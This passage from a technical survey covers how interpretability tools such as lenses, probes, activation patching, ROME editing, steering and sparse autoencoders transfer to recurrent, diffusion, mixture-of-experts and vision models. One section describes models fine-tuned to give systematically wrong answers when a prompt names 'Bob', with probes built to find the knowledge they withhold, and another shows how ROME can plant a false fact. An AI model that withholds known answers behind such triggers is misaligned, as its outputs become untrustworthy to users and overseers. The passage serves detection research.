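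Deleting half of a model's memory creates a condition that did not occur in its training, which could itself cause some of these failures. Afendulev and colleagues therefore also paired the cache from one context with the state from another. On at least 99% of items, the fact in the answer came from the cache and the answer's language came from the state. A purely recurrent model has no such cache, so its state must carry facts too.

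Some steering methods for transformers adjust individual attention heads, which Mamba does not have. In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Sunku Mohan, Gupta and colleagues (2026) instead used Mamba's hidden attention matrices to help select activations in its recurrent blocks, then multiplied those activations by 2 or 5. Benchmark performance rose by an average of 8.27% across seven models. In a 130-million-parameter Mamba model, however, the selection covered 668 of 768 candidates, so the gain may come from amplifying most of a layer rather than a narrow bottleneck.

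### Reading predictions from intermediate layers

The logit lens shows what a network would predict if it stopped at an intermediate layer. It relies on the way each layer adds its output to the residual stream:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+F_\ell(h_\ell)$$

Here F is whatever the layer computes. The model's final scores for the next token, called logits, are therefore

$$\text{logits}=\mathrm{LayerNorm}\Bigl[h_\ell+\sum_{j=\ell}^{L}F_j(h_j)\Bigr]W_U$$

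LayerNorm rescales the vector to a standard size, and W_U turns it into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The logit lens simply leaves out the sum, which is the contribution of the remaining layers:

$$\mathrm{LogitLens}(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LayerNorm}[h_\ell]\,W_U$$

Intermediate layers may represent information differently from the last one, so the tuned lens first applies a learned linear correction at each layer:

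$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_\ell(h_\ell)=\mathrm{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell+b_\ell)$$

Researchers train A and b to make the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

These equations hold whether F contains attention, a convolution or a recurrence, as long as each layer only adds to the stream. Modern networks meet this condition because they are "pre-norm", meaning that each layer normalises a copy of the stream, then adds its output to the unnormalised stream. The first transformer, from 2017, normalised the stream itself after every addition, which rescaled everything that earlier layers had contributed, so the sum above does not hold for it. Paulo and colleagues consider it unclear whether the approach suits such models, so the lenses may fit Mamba better than they fit the first transformer. The tuned lens draws partly on earlier work on ResNets, which are convolutional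 image classifiers with residual connections.

Paulo and colleagues trained tuned lenses for three sizes of Mamba and a 3-billion-parameter RWKV, and compared them with lenses for Pythia transformers, which were trained on the same text collection, the Pile. They measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. As in transformers, the recurrent models' tuned lenses had lower perplexity than the logit lens at every layer, and their perplexity fell steadily with depth.

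Mamba's logit lens perplexity was much higher than RWKV's in early layers, though the two were similar in later ones. The cause was Mamba's tied embeddings, which transformers can also have, and not its recurrence. A model with tied embeddings uses the same matrix to turn tokens into vectors at the input and to turn vectors into token scores at the output. The earliest layers still hold mostly the input token's own vector, so a lens applied there reads out the token the model has just seen instead of a prediction. Mamba's tuned lens perplexity was also higher than that of the other models at the same relative depth, and Paulo and colleagues suspect the same cause.

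### Probing models that give false answers

For the probing test, Paulo and colleagues fine-tuned eleven copies of Mamba and eleven of BTLM, each on a different task with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". The researchers then trained probes on easy "Alice" questions and tested them on hard "Bob" questions. A probe that still finds the right answer has detected information that the model represents but does not output.

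The probe scores are AUROCs, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen true example above a randomly chosen false one, so chance is 0.5. Six probing methods averaged between 0.71 and 0.78 on Mamba and between 0.66 and 0.75 on BTLM. A summary table in the paper gives one of the BTLM probes a score of 0.52, but its results on the separate tasks average 0.71. In a related test, a detector had to flag hard "Bob" questions as unusual. It did slightly worse on Mamba, scoring 0.76 to 0.82, than on BTLM, where it scored 0.81 to 0.85.

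The averages combine very different results across tasks. On both models, the probes averaged 0.92 or more on sentiment but were close to chance on modular arithmetic and squaring. Mamba itself scored only 0.59 on hard modular problems even when the prompt contained "Alice", so there may have been little knowledge to find. But it scored 0.77 on squaring, so the probes apparently missed information that the model could use. The probes failed in almost the same way on the transformer, which suggests that the failures come from the probes or the tasks rather than from recurrence.

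### Tracing and editing facts

Unlike Paulo and colleagues, Sharma, Atkinson and Bau (2024) tested tools that trace a computation through a network's components. Their paper, *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba*, examines factual recall, again in a 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba, and compares that model with a Pythia transformer of the same size.

They began with activation patching. Given "Michael Jordan professionally played", the model predicts "basketball". If the name is Pelé, it predicts "soccer". Sharma and colleagues ran the Pelé prompt, copied in one activation from the Jordan run, and measured how much of the probability of "basketball" came back:

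$$\text{indirect effect}=\frac{p_{\text{patched}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}{p_{\text{Jordan}}-p_{\text{Pelé}}}$$

A value of 1 means that the patch fully restored the original probability. Across 400 facts, the effect was strong in early to middle layers at the last token of the subject's name, and in later layers at the end of the prompt. Earlier researchers had found the same pattern in GPT models.

The procedure transferred unchanged, but Mamba's components did not play exactly the same roles as a transformer's. In transformers, attention matters mainly at the end of the prompt and feed-forward layers mainly at the subject. The output of Mamba's state-space component behaved like attention, but no Mamba component had a strong effect only at the subject. This made it harder to decide where to edit a fact.

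The editing method was ROME (rank-one model editing), which can change a fact so that the model completes "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England". It treats a weight matrix W as a memory that maps keys to values. The key *k* is the vector that enters the matrix at the last token of the subject. ROME uses gradient descent to find a value *v* that makes the model give the new answer, then adds a matrix Δ such that

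$$(W+\Delta)\,k\approx v$$

Δ is rank-one (the product of a column vector and a row vector), which limits how much of the matrix changes.

In a transformer, the edited matrix W belongs to a feed-forward layer. Mamba has no such layers, so Sharma and colleagues tried editing the three projection matrices in each Mamba block: one that feeds the convolution and state-space component, one that feeds the gate, and one that produces the block's output. They tested 2,000 edits, checking that the model still gave the new answer when the prompt was reworded and that related facts didn't change. Editing worked for all three matrices over a range of early and middle layers.

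The editing method transferred, and it gave the best results overall when applied to the output matrix. The gate matrix looked like the closest counterpart to a feed-forward layer, since its output bypasses the convolution and state-space component, but edits to it suddenly became less effective at some middle layers.

Attention knockout, which tests whether information travels from one token to another, was harder to adapt. In a transformer, researchers set the relevant attention score to minus infinity, which makes the attention weight zero. Mamba's hidden attention matrices give the corresponding contribution in the state-space component, so Sharma and colleagues tried subtracting it. The model could often still use information from the blocked token, because Mamba's convolution had already mixed that token into the next three positions. The nonlinear function after the convolution makes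 this leaked information difficult to calculate.

Sharma and colleagues settled for replacing a token's input to the convolution with an average over many tokens, which blocks its information from reaching any later position. The results resembled the information flow others had found in GPT models. But the method also affects every position between the blocked token and the end of the prompt, so they could not draw firm conclusions about the role of the final position.

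### Patching circuits and hybrid models

Ensign and Garriga-Alonso had a similar experience with indirect object identification. Because Mamba's layers add to a residual stream, they could test the connection from layer *i* to layer *j* exactly as in a transformer, by swapping one term in the sum:

$$\text{input}_j-\text{output}_i+\text{output}_i^{\,\text{altered prompt}}$$

Testing every connection this way takes many runs. Edge attribution patching, an existing shortcut, uses gradients to estimate all the effects at once. To get a separate score for each token position, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso only had to leave out the step that sums over positions.

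The researchers needed new places to intervene inside the layers. They separately patched the parts of the convolution that read the current token and each earlier one, as well as the recurrent state at individual positions. This let them trace what layer 39 does with the names. Removing that layer's connections to every position except the final one lowered accuracy only from 85.2% to 83.8%.

Adding a difference of averages, the idea behind contrastive activation addition, also worked inside the recurrent layer. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso took the input to layer 39's state-space component, subtracted the average input for one name and added the average for another. The model then preferred the new name more than 95% of the time. Averages from first and second mentions of a name were much less interchangeable, so the representation includes more than the name itself.

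Patching has also worked on recent hybrid models. Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026, *Who Asks, Who Answers*) studied Qwen3.5-9B, which has one attention layer after every three recurrent layers. Their prompts contained a dictionary of eight entries and a question about one of them. They ran the model on two prompts with the same dictionary but different questions, and copied the output of one group of recurrent layers at the final position from one run into the other. When they copied the group just before the attention layer that does the lookup, the model answered the other prompt's question in 97–99% of cases. Patching any other group had no effect.

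Zeng and colleagues had to adapt the method in one way, by patching three layers together, because patching a single recurrent layer mostly had little effect. Their results also show why the choice of intervention matters. Deleting the crucial group of layers left accuracy at 100% on the main prompt format, since later attention layers compensated, but it reduced the share of attention that the lookup layer gave to the correct entry from 0.83 to 0.06. Copying the group's recurrent state also redirected the answer. Afendulev and colleagues found that the state alone cannot retrieve a value. Both findings can be true if the state holds what the question asks for and the attention cache holds the answer.

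### Why vector features do not fit a matrix memory

Sparse autoencoders also work on recurrent models, as long as they read the residual stream. *VFUSE* (2026), which applies them to a protein model, gives the standard form. For an activation *x*,

$$z=\sigma(Ex+a),\qquad \hat{x}=Dz+c$$

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\bigl[\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2\bigr]+\lambda\,S(z)$$

The encoder matrix E and a nonlinear function σ turn *x* into feature strengths *z*. The decoder matrix D holds one direction per feature, and the reconstruction x̂ is the sum of these directions weighted by *z*. The vectors *a* and *c* are learned offsets. In the loss, the first term penalises poor reconstruction, and S(z) penalises many active features. Some versions omit the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the strongest features. The input can be any vector. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and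 Transformers* (2026) used an ordinary autoencoder of this kind on the residual stream of a small Mamba model, with 12,288 features for 768-dimensional vectors.

The recurrent state is a different matter. Barez and colleagues list how such states store and update information, and whether they pack several features into the same space, among the questions that transformer research has not addressed. In several newer models, the state is a matrix. Gated DeltaNet, the recurrent layer in Qwen3.5, updates a matrix S in each of its heads at every token:

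$$S_t=\alpha_t\,(I-\beta_t k_t k_t^\top)\,S_{t-1}+\beta_t\,k_t v_t^\top$$

The gate α makes old content fade, and the term in brackets erases some of what the state held under the current key *k*. The last term, the write, multiplies the key by a value *v* to make a rank-one matrix. For the key (1, 0) and the value (3, 5), with β equal to 1, this matrix has 3 and 5 in its first row and zeros in its second. Later tokens read the state with a query vector. The query (1, 0) matches the key and returns (3, 5), while the query (0, 1) returns (0, 0).

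A feature from the residual stream is a single vector, so it cannot replace this matrix and has no key for later queries to match. A researcher could flatten the 128 × 128 state into a vector of 16,384 numbers and train an ordinary autoencoder on it. Its features would have the right number of entries, but each could blend up to 128 separate writes, so the effect of replacing a single write with one of them would be hard to interpret.

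### WriteSAE

*WriteSAE* (Young, 2026) gave the features the same form as the writes. Each feature, which Young calls an atom, is a rank-one matrix made from two vectors of 128 numbers, so it takes 256 numbers to describe instead of 16,384. Young ran 5,000 passages of web text through Qwen3.5-0.8B, recorded the recurrent states at three layers, and trained autoencoders to reconstruct them. Each autoencoder had 2,048 atoms, with at most 32 active at a time. In the head that Young studied most closely, only 316 of the 2,048 atoms were active on held-out text.

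Young tested whether an atom has the same effect on the model as a write, since good reconstruction does not show that it does. At a token where the autoencoder is active, the test replaces the layer's write with the strongest atom, scaled by its activation, and lets the model continue. One comparison run deletes the write without replacing it, and another replaces it with a random atom at the same scale. Young used KL divergence, which is zero when nothing changes, to measure how far each change moved the model's next-token probabilities from their original values.

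The learned atom did less damage than deletion at 92.4% of 4,851 positions, in tests of one head in each of three layers. The average over the 15 usable heads in one of those layers was 89.3%, so the result was not due to a lucky choice of head.

Although the atoms do better than deletion, that is a modest standard. They carry some of the information in a write but are not close substitutes for it. At layer 9, the median divergence was 0.40 with the atom and 1.09 with deletion, so the atom avoided a little over 60% of the damage. At layers 1 and 17, it avoided less than 30%. In the most closely studied head, inserting an atom still changed the model's top prediction at about 40% of positions, compared with 63–70% for deletion.

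It is also unclear whether the special design was necessary on this model. Young trained an ordinary autoencoder on the flattened state and extracted the strongest rank-one part of its reconstruction. That part did better than deletion at 91.36% of positions, compared with 91.25% for WriteSAE on the same positions.

Young also derived a formula for how an added atom changes the logit of a later token:

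$$\Delta\text{logit}\approx G\,\langle w,q\rangle\,\langle v,u\rangle$$

The atom consists of *w*, which acts as a key, and *v*, which acts as a value. *G* is how much of the atom remains after gating by the time of the later token, *q* is that token's query, and *u* is the word's output vector. The formula accounted for 98% of the variation in measured effects on Gated DeltaNet. Young says in the main text that it has no fitted parameters, but in the appendix that *G* was fitted numerically. When Young used the approach to choose new directions to write, it predicted the correct sign in 84.6% of trials, but the correlation between predicted and measured changes was only 0.16.

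Writing the directions into the state still changed the model's output. Young wrote them at three consecutive positions, at three times the size of the model's own writes. Target words that the model had initially ranked between 100th and 1,000th then appeared in every continuation, up from a third. Across all types of target word, the share of continuations containing the target rose from 8.3% to 25.0%, but targets unrelated to the context never appeared.

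Mamba-2's writes have a different form, so Young changed the form of the atoms to match. In the one head tested, these atoms did better than deletion at 88.1% of 2,500 positions. The matching design did seem to help here, since it scored 82.9% in a separate comparison, while the flattened version scored 76.3%.

The replacement test failed on three other models, again with one head tested in each:

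| Model | Positions where the atom did better than deletion |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B (Gated DeltaNet) | 92.4% |
| Mamba-2, 370 million parameters | 88.1% |
| DeltaNet, 1.3 billion | 48.3% |
| Qwen3.5-4B (Gated DeltaNet) | 48% |
| RWKV-7, 1.5 billion | 45.3% |

The 45.3% figure contradicts the statement in Young's discussion that atoms also do better than deletion on RWKV-7. The autoencoder reconstructed the state more accurately on the larger Qwen model than on the smaller one, yet its atoms were no better than deletion. Young argues that training rewards reconstructing the whole state, while the test needs atoms that match individual writes, and that these goals diverge in larger models.

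The DeltaNet result supports the same conclusion. Some of its atoms aligned almost perfectly with the model's own writes, with a median cosine similarity of 0.997, compared with 0.262 on the small Qwen model and 0.058 on Mamba-2. But this DeltaNet has no gate to make old writes fade, so accumulated history dominates its state, and an atom that matches the average write may still be wrong for a particular one.

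The logit formula did not work on Mamba-2 or the larger Qwen model, and the attempt to insert chosen words failed on Mamba-2 in 3,600 trials. When retrained with a different random seed, fewer than 1% of the atoms closely matched the originals, although the broad types of atom recurred.

### Does a shared part predict success?

Most of these cases fit a simple rule, which is that a tool carries over where the part it reads or changes is shared.

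| Tool | Part it needs | Shared with transformers? | Result on recurrent models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive activation addition, probes | Residual stream | Yes | Similar to a matched transformer |
| Logit and tuned lenses | Pre-norm residual stream and output matrix | Yes | Worked, with differences due to tied embeddings |
| Patching between layers | Residual stream | Yes | Worked unchanged |
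| ROME | Matrix that can store a fact | Yes, but in a different component | Worked after a search for the best matrix |
| Attention knockout | Separate link between two tokens | No | Only a blunter version worked |
| Features from the residual stream, used to replace a write | Vector-shaped target | No | Could not be applied |

Relevance propagation also fits this pattern, because it passes through every component and so needs a separate rule for each one that recurrent models don't share with transformers. The pattern only concerns whether a tool transfers, and a tool that transfers can still be weak. For example, sycophancy was hard to steer in both Mamba, a recurrent model, and BTLM, a transformer.

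ROME works without the feed-forward layers it was designed for, so the "part" has to be a mathematical property rather than a named component. This makes the rule more useful but also easier to abuse, since after any success researchers can probably find some property that the two models share. The rule predicts transfer only if researchers specify the shared property in advance. Paulo and colleagues did this for the tuned lens. Before testing it on recurrent models, they argued from the pre-norm design that it should work.

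WriteSAE is the clearest exception. The two Qwen models use the same kind of recurrent layer and the same form of write, but replacement worked on the smaller model and failed at the head tested in the larger one. Replacement also failed on DeltaNet, whose writes are also rank-one, but succeeded on Mamba-2 with atoms of another form. A researcher can apply a tool to a model that shares the right part, but the trained result may not reflect what the model does. Replacement failed in the larger Qwen model even though reconstruction error was low, so each new model needs a causal test such as replacement, even within one family.

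## What must be redesigned for diffusion models, mixtures of experts and other kinds of data?

Diffusion language models and mixtures of experts usually keep the transformer's residual stream, so tools that read the stream carry over to them, as they did to recurrent models. But researchers have to settle questions that don't arise with an ordinary GPT-style model. With a diffusion model, they have to choose which of its changing activations to study and when to intervene. In a mixture of experts, a small change in one layer can change which experts run in later layers. With images and biological sequences, working out what a tool has found is harder than fitting the tool.

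### Which positions to train on and where to steer

A masked diffusion model is trained to fill in hidden tokens. For each text, the training procedure picks a masking rate between 0 and 1 at random and hides that share of the tokens. At a rate of one half, "The cat sat on the mat" might become "The ___ sat ___ ___ mat". During generation, each position attends to positions on both sides, so its activation can keep changing after its token is final.

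Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on activations from every token of ordinary text. A diffusion model has to predict the words at masked positions but already has the words at unmasked ones, so in DLM-Scope, Wang and colleagues trained separate autoencoders for the two kinds of position. They did this for two diffusion models, Dream-7B and LLaDA-8B, and trained ordinary autoencoders on two autoregressive models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-7B and LLaMA-3-8B. All the autoencoders used 150 million tokens from the same collection of texts, and each pair of models used the same six layers.

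Steering raises a similar question. In a GPT-style model, a steering vector changes each position once, as the model reaches it. In a diffusion model, the researcher has to choose both positions and steps. At step *k*, DLM-Scope changes the matrix X of residual stream vectors, which has one row per position, to

$$X_k^{\text{steer}}=X_k+\alpha\,m_f\,s_k\,v_f^{\top}$$

Here v_f is the direction of feature *f*, m_f sets its typical size, α is the steering strength, and s_k has a 1 for each position to steer and a 0 for the others. Wang and colleagues steered at all 30 denoising steps. They steered every position in Dream but only the masked positions in LLaDA, so their main results do not show which choice is better.

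They scored steering as S = C + 0.3P. C measures how much more the text expresses the chosen concept, and P is the relative fall in perplexity, which is negative if the text becomes less fluent. These are the scores with 80 active features:

| Layer | Qwen-2.5-7B | Dream, trained on unmasked positions | Dream, trained on masked positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.11 |
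| 10 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| 14 | 0.14 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 23 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.24 |
| 27 | −0.02 | 0.38 | 0.29 |

Dream had the best score at every layer except 14, but neither choice of training positions was consistently better. In the other pair, LLaDA's best score at layer 26 was 0.20 and LLaMA's was 0.04. At layer 1, LLaMA scored −2.29 and LLaDA 0.13. By the formula, LLaMA's score means that steering multiplied its perplexity by about nine, so the gap at layer 1 reflects damage to LLaMA more than successful steering of LLaDA.

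Perplexity may also overstate LLaDA's fluency. Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah (2026) found in *Steering Without Breaking* that strong steering made LLaDA repeat itself, and repetitive text has low perplexity because it is easy to predict. On Dream, perplexity agreed fairly well with a language model's ratings of fluency, so the comparison between Dream and Qwen is the more reliable of the two.

Wang and colleagues also tested how much the models' loss changed when they replaced a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction. The loss normally rises, because the reconstruction leaves something out. In early layers of both diffusion models, however, an autoencoder with few active features lowered the loss on masked tokens. This effect was absent or much weaker in the autoregressive models. A lower loss still means that the autoencoder has not reproduced the activations faithfully,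 because a faithful reconstruction would leave the loss unchanged. The paper does not establish why the loss fell.

Autoencoders trained on Dream's base version mostly transferred well to its instruction-tuned version. At layers 1 to 23, they worked almost as well as new ones. At layer 27, where steering scored highest, they raised the loss much more.

### When to steer

A diffusion model's activations contain information about the progress of denoising as well as the text. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) reports that average activations in LLaDA and Dream closely track how much of the denoising is complete. If two texts are at different stages, the difference between their activations therefore reflects both content and stage. *ILRR* (2026), which steers generated text towards a reference text, deals with this by masking the reference again at each step to the same level as the text being generated.

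The properties of a text also settle at different times. Zhou and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on four diffusion models, then tracked the features associated with topic, sentiment and style during generation. In the small model MDLM, the topic features reached half of their final growth after 2% of the steps, while the sentiment features took 23%. In Dream, the features barely changed until the final quarter of the steps. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this is because Dream's developers started from an autoregressive model.

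Steering with the same strength throughout therefore spends much of its effort at the wrong time. Suppose that steering with strength α_t at step *t* moves the text towards the target by s_t α_t and does damage of ½c_t α_t². The schedule that reaches a given effect with the least damage is

$$\alpha_t\propto\frac{s_t}{c_t}$$

For example, take two steps with equal damage coefficients (c = 1) and sensitivities of 3 and 1. Steering with strengths of 3 and 1 produces a total effect of 9 + 1 = 10 and damage of 5. Constant steering produces the same effect with a strength of 2.5 at both steps, but the damage is 6.25.

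Nobody can observe s and c directly, so Zhou and colleagues approximated the schedule. They divided generation into blocks, measured how much of a property's feature growth occurred in each block, and set each block's steering strength in proportion. The table compares this adaptive schedule with constant steering and with a contrastive vector, the difference of averages described in earlier sections. Each cell shows a classifier's confidence that the text has the target property, then a fluency rating from 1 to 5, averaged over topic, sentiment and style.

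| Model | Unsteered | Features, constant | Features, adaptive | Contrastive vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDLM | 34%, 2.32 | 90%, 2.06 | 89%, 2.15 | 70%, 1.34 |
| SEDD | 33%, 2.23 | 98%, 2.00 | 89%, 2.17 | 97%, 2.12 |
| LLaDA | 35%, 3.56 | 95%, 2.56 | 85%, 2.97 | 53%, 3.41 |
| Dream | 31%, 3.75 | 100%, 2.05 | 99%, 2.21 | 96%, 2.96 |

The adaptive schedule preserved fluency better than constant steering on all four models, but gave less control on SEDD and LLaDA. At equal levels of control, it had better quality 82% of the time. The advantage was least reliable on Dream, where the three properties settle at nearly the same time. When Zhou and colleagues steered several properties of Dream's text at once, the adaptive schedule had slightly lower average fluency than constant steering.

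The contrastive vector, which needed no autoencoder, controlled Dream nearly as well as the features did and caused much less damage. It also did well on SEDD but badly on MDLM and LLaDA. A method designed for diffusion models is therefore not always better than one borrowed from transformers, though the feature-based methods worked on more of the models.

Other researchers change the vector as well as its strength. To reduce hallucinations, *TRACESTEER* (2026) builds a new vector at each step from the model's current activations and its previous draft of the answer. Diffusion models also allow a kind of steering that autoregressive models like GPT do not. *Token Commitment as a Control Surface for Steering Masked Diffusion Generation* (2026) points out that an autoregressive model always finalises its words from left to right, while a diffusion model has to select which positions to finalise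 next.

That order can greatly affect accuracy. Wang and colleagues tested Dream on 800 school mathematics questions, finalising one token per step. Accuracy was 8% with a random order, and 56% and 59% with two orders that finalised the model's most confident predictions first. With those two orders, the features at masked positions changed more in the early steps and then settled quickly. This may be a coincidence, since the study compared only three orders, but researchers can use autoencoders to study this kind of pattern only in a diffusion model.

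### One patch, two causes

Activation patching assumes that the rest of the network stays the same apart from its response to the patched activation. In a mixture of experts, the patch can also change which experts run afterwards.

Suppose that a model prefers answer A to answer B, and a researcher patches one activation in an early layer. On its own, the new activation would raise the preference for A by 0.1. But it also slightly changes the input to a later router, which runs only the expert with the highest score. The patch changes expert P's score from 0.52 to 0.49 and expert Q's from 0.48 to 0.51, so the router switches from P to Q. P added 0.6 to the preference for A, whereas Q subtracts 0.3. The switch therefore changes the preference by −0.9, and the researcher measures a total effect of −0.8. This effect is negative only because the router switched between two experts with nearly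 equal scores, but it could be misread as evidence that the new activation itself favours B.

Gradients miss the switch altogether. Imagine applying the patch gradually, from t = 0 to t = 1. Expert P's lead is 0.04 − 0.06t, so the experts switch at t = 2/3. The preference changes smoothly before and after that point, and jumps when the model reaches it. If f(t) is the preference and the switches occur at points τ_j, then

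$$f(1)-f(0)=\int_0^1 f'(t)\,dt+\sum_j\bigl[f(\tau_j^+)-f(\tau_j^-)\bigr]$$

In the example, this is −0.8 = 0.1 − 0.9. A method that adds up gradients captures only the 0.1, no matter how many steps it uses.

Integrated gradients lose completeness in mixtures of experts because these models are not smooth enough for the property to hold. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, measured the shortfall on OLMoE, a small mixture of experts, using 60 factual questions. With 200 gradient steps, the scores failed to account for a median of 47% of the change in output. The shortfall was 56% with 20 steps and 121% with 50, so taking more steps did not reliably help. Nguyen then forced the model to use the same experts at every step as it had on the real input, while letting their weights vary. This reduced the shortfall to 37% with 50 steps and 17% with 200.

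Nguyen also tested a masked diffusion model, Steerling-8B. It also makes discrete choices, about which positions to unmask, but it makes them during generation, so the attribution method can replay them. For this model, the shortfall generally shrank as the number of steps grew, to 13% with 2,048 steps on one version. The two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is only suggestive.

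An incomplete attribution can still be useful. On OLMoE, even without fixed routing, removing tokens in order of their attribution scores had more effect than removing them at random for 91% of the outputs tested.

### What fixing the routing leaves out

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding MoE Decisions Beyond Gradients*, studied the problem in two larger models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma4-26B-A4B. At the last token of a multiple-choice question, they replaced one of the eight active experts with an inactive one in two or three chosen layers. They measured how much this changed the gap between the logits of the reference answer and the highest-scoring alternative. The replacements changed which experts were chosen in at least one other layer 91.5% of the time on Qwen and 83.5% on Gemma.

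A gradient-based method that also used second derivatives predicted the effects on Qwen with an average error of 0.0553. When Xu and colleagues held the later choices of experts fixed, the error fell to 0.0002 on Qwen and from 0.1215 to 0.0014 on Gemma. When the choices were free to change, sampling the gradients at 20 points instead of 5 made almost no difference, as expected from the equation above.

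However, fixing the routing does more than remove noise. It kept over 90% of the average size of the effects, but it changed the effects of individual replacements a lot. On Qwen, the average effect with normal routing was 0.108, and fixing the routing changed the effect of each replacement by an average of 0.058. An experiment with fixed routing therefore shows what an expert's output contributes if everything else runs as before, but not what the same replacement would do in the real model, where later routers can respond.

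To predict the real effect, Xu and colleagues added a correction to the gradient-based estimate:

$$\hat\Delta=\hat\Delta_{\text{gradient}}+S_{\text{free}}-S_{\text{fixed}}$$

Both S terms come from a simplified model of how the routers respond. This model uses the experts' recorded outputs, including outputs from some experts that the router did not select. S_free lets later layers change experts, and S_fixed does not. The correction reduced the error by 60–63% on Qwen and by 22–47% on Gemma. It also made important experts easier to find. On Qwen, the corrected method found 79% of the five combinations of replacements with the largest effects, compared with 63% for the gradient-based method. At present, though, calculating the prediction takes longer than running the edited model and measuring the effect directly.

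### From a layer to an expert

Even when a patch clearly works, it may not show which expert was responsible. In *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models*, Lu, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) gave two models prompts about facts and added noise to the subject's name, which made the models less likely to answer correctly. They then restored the original output of one layer's experts at the last token. To separate the experts' contributions, they calculated how much the layer's output changed without each expert, keeping the router's choices and the other experts' weights fixed.

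The same procedure ran on both models, but the finding that one expert has a special role did not transfer from Qwen3 to Mixtral. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer and uses 8 at a time, a single expert in layer 44 accounted for 51% of the layer's average effect. Its output helped only when it came from the same fact. In Mixtral-8x7B, which uses 2 of 8 experts, the expert that Lu and colleagues selected helped less than other active experts did. Restoring both experts that the router had chosen helped more than restoring other pairs. Lu and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's smaller experts may have narrower roles, though the models differ in too many ways to test this.

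Researchers can also patch the router. *RouteVerify* (Du, Rossi and Hu, 2026) asked nine mixture-of-experts models to judge whether a step in a worked solution was correct. Simple probes using only the router's scores could tell correct steps from incorrect ones, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.88 on the eight models where the probes were tested. Replacing the scores in every layer with scores from another solution also changed the models' judgements. These results could mean that the router passes on information about correctness.

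Du and colleagues show why this may be wrong. Suppose a model gives a correct step a score of −1 and an incorrect one +1, where positive means "incorrect". An intervention that merely disrupts the model might move both scores to 0. Each score would then have moved towards the other, as if the swap had transferred information about correctness. To rule this out, they kept the judged step fixed and compared the effects of inserting router scores from a correct step and from an incorrect one. When they replaced the router scores in every layer, the difference was clearly above zero in only one of the nine models. The same test on the residual stream found a difference in eight models, so the test can detect one.

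Du and colleagues also had to adjust the technique for each model. Some of the nine have a shared expert that runs for every token, and Gemma has an ordinary feed-forward branch alongside its experts. Patching only the selected experts' output therefore meant deciding, for each architecture, where that output began and ended. Knowing that a model is a mixture of experts is not enough to determine how a patching tool should work on it.

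### An autoencoder that uses the router

Routing can also help a tool that is designed to use it. In *The Router Already Knows*, Bistras and Johnson (2026) built an autoencoder with a separate set of 512 features for each of the 128 experts in one layer of Gemma 4. When the router selects eight experts, the autoencoder can use only those experts' features. It explained 51.8% of the variance in the experts' outputs, compared with 48.1% for a design of the same size that ignored the experts' identities. Shuffling the match between experts and feature sets for every text reduced the 51.8% to 38.7%.

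Part of this gain arises because each expert can write to at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions of the residual stream, so knowing which expert ran already narrows down its possible outputs. The specialised design was also slightly slower to train. Bistras and Johnson tested only one layer and did not test whether the features are easier to understand or have the right causal effects. WriteSAE failed on a larger Qwen model despite accurate reconstruction, so it would be better to run those tests before calling the new design an improvement.

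### Fitting features to images

A sparse autoencoder accepts any vector, so training one on images can be much like training one on text. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), for example, trains an ordinary sparse autoencoder on vision transformers by sampling the residual stream at random image patches instead of tokens.

Convolutional networks take a little more work because each layer produces a grid of activation vectors, one for each position in the image. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) applied autoencoders to the early layers of an image classifier that researchers had already studied neuron by neuron. Gorton sampled ten positions per image, favouring those with large activations, because much of a typical image is background that produces small ones.

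Gorton also had to deal with InceptionV1's branches, which run filters of different sizes side by side. To save computation, Gorton trained on only one branch in each of the two deepest layers studied, assuming that each feature would stay within the branch best suited to it. Later experiments showed that this assumption was often wrong. In one of those layers, even the most concentrated feature had only about 80% of its weight on the branch Gorton had used, and many features were spread more widely. An autoencoder trained on only one branch can therefore miss features without any sign of a problem.

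Autoencoders may also need different settings for images and text. *Prisma* (2025), a toolkit for vision models, reports that autoencoders for the image model CLIP used about 500 or more active features per patch, while those for GPT-2 small used 12 to 74 per token with similar reconstruction accuracy. Some of this gap may arise because patches and tokens carry different amounts of information. But *Prisma* also found that some features still responded to unrelated things when only 64 or 128 could be active. Its training methods came from language research, and methods designed for images might do better.

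Image diffusion models also have this problem, and interpretability methods must handle their many denoising steps as well. *DifFRACT* (2026) traces circuits in the image model FLUX with transcoders, which are sparse networks that predict a layer's output from its input. The transcoders include a scale that changes with the denoising step, and the tracing method has to account for the gates that FLUX applies to each feed-forward layer's output.

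### Labelling the features

Fitting produces thousands of unlabelled directions. For text, a language model can do much of the labelling. Wang and colleagues showed GPT-4o-mini the passages that most strongly activated a feature in Dream and asked for a one-sentence description. The model then used its description to predict which of a new set of passages would activate the feature. For a feature that responds to mentions of the Internet of Things, its predictions were right for 93% of the passages. For another, it wrote "the lowercase letter e" and predicted that all 14 passages would activate the feature, but only 4 did. The procedure can expose a bad label, but it requires a labelling model that can read the data.

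Gorton used other methods to label features in InceptionV1. One was to look at images that activated a feature weakly as well as those that activated it most strongly, because the top examples alone can make a feature seem more consistent than it is. Another was feature visualisation, which adjusts an artificial image until it activates the feature strongly.

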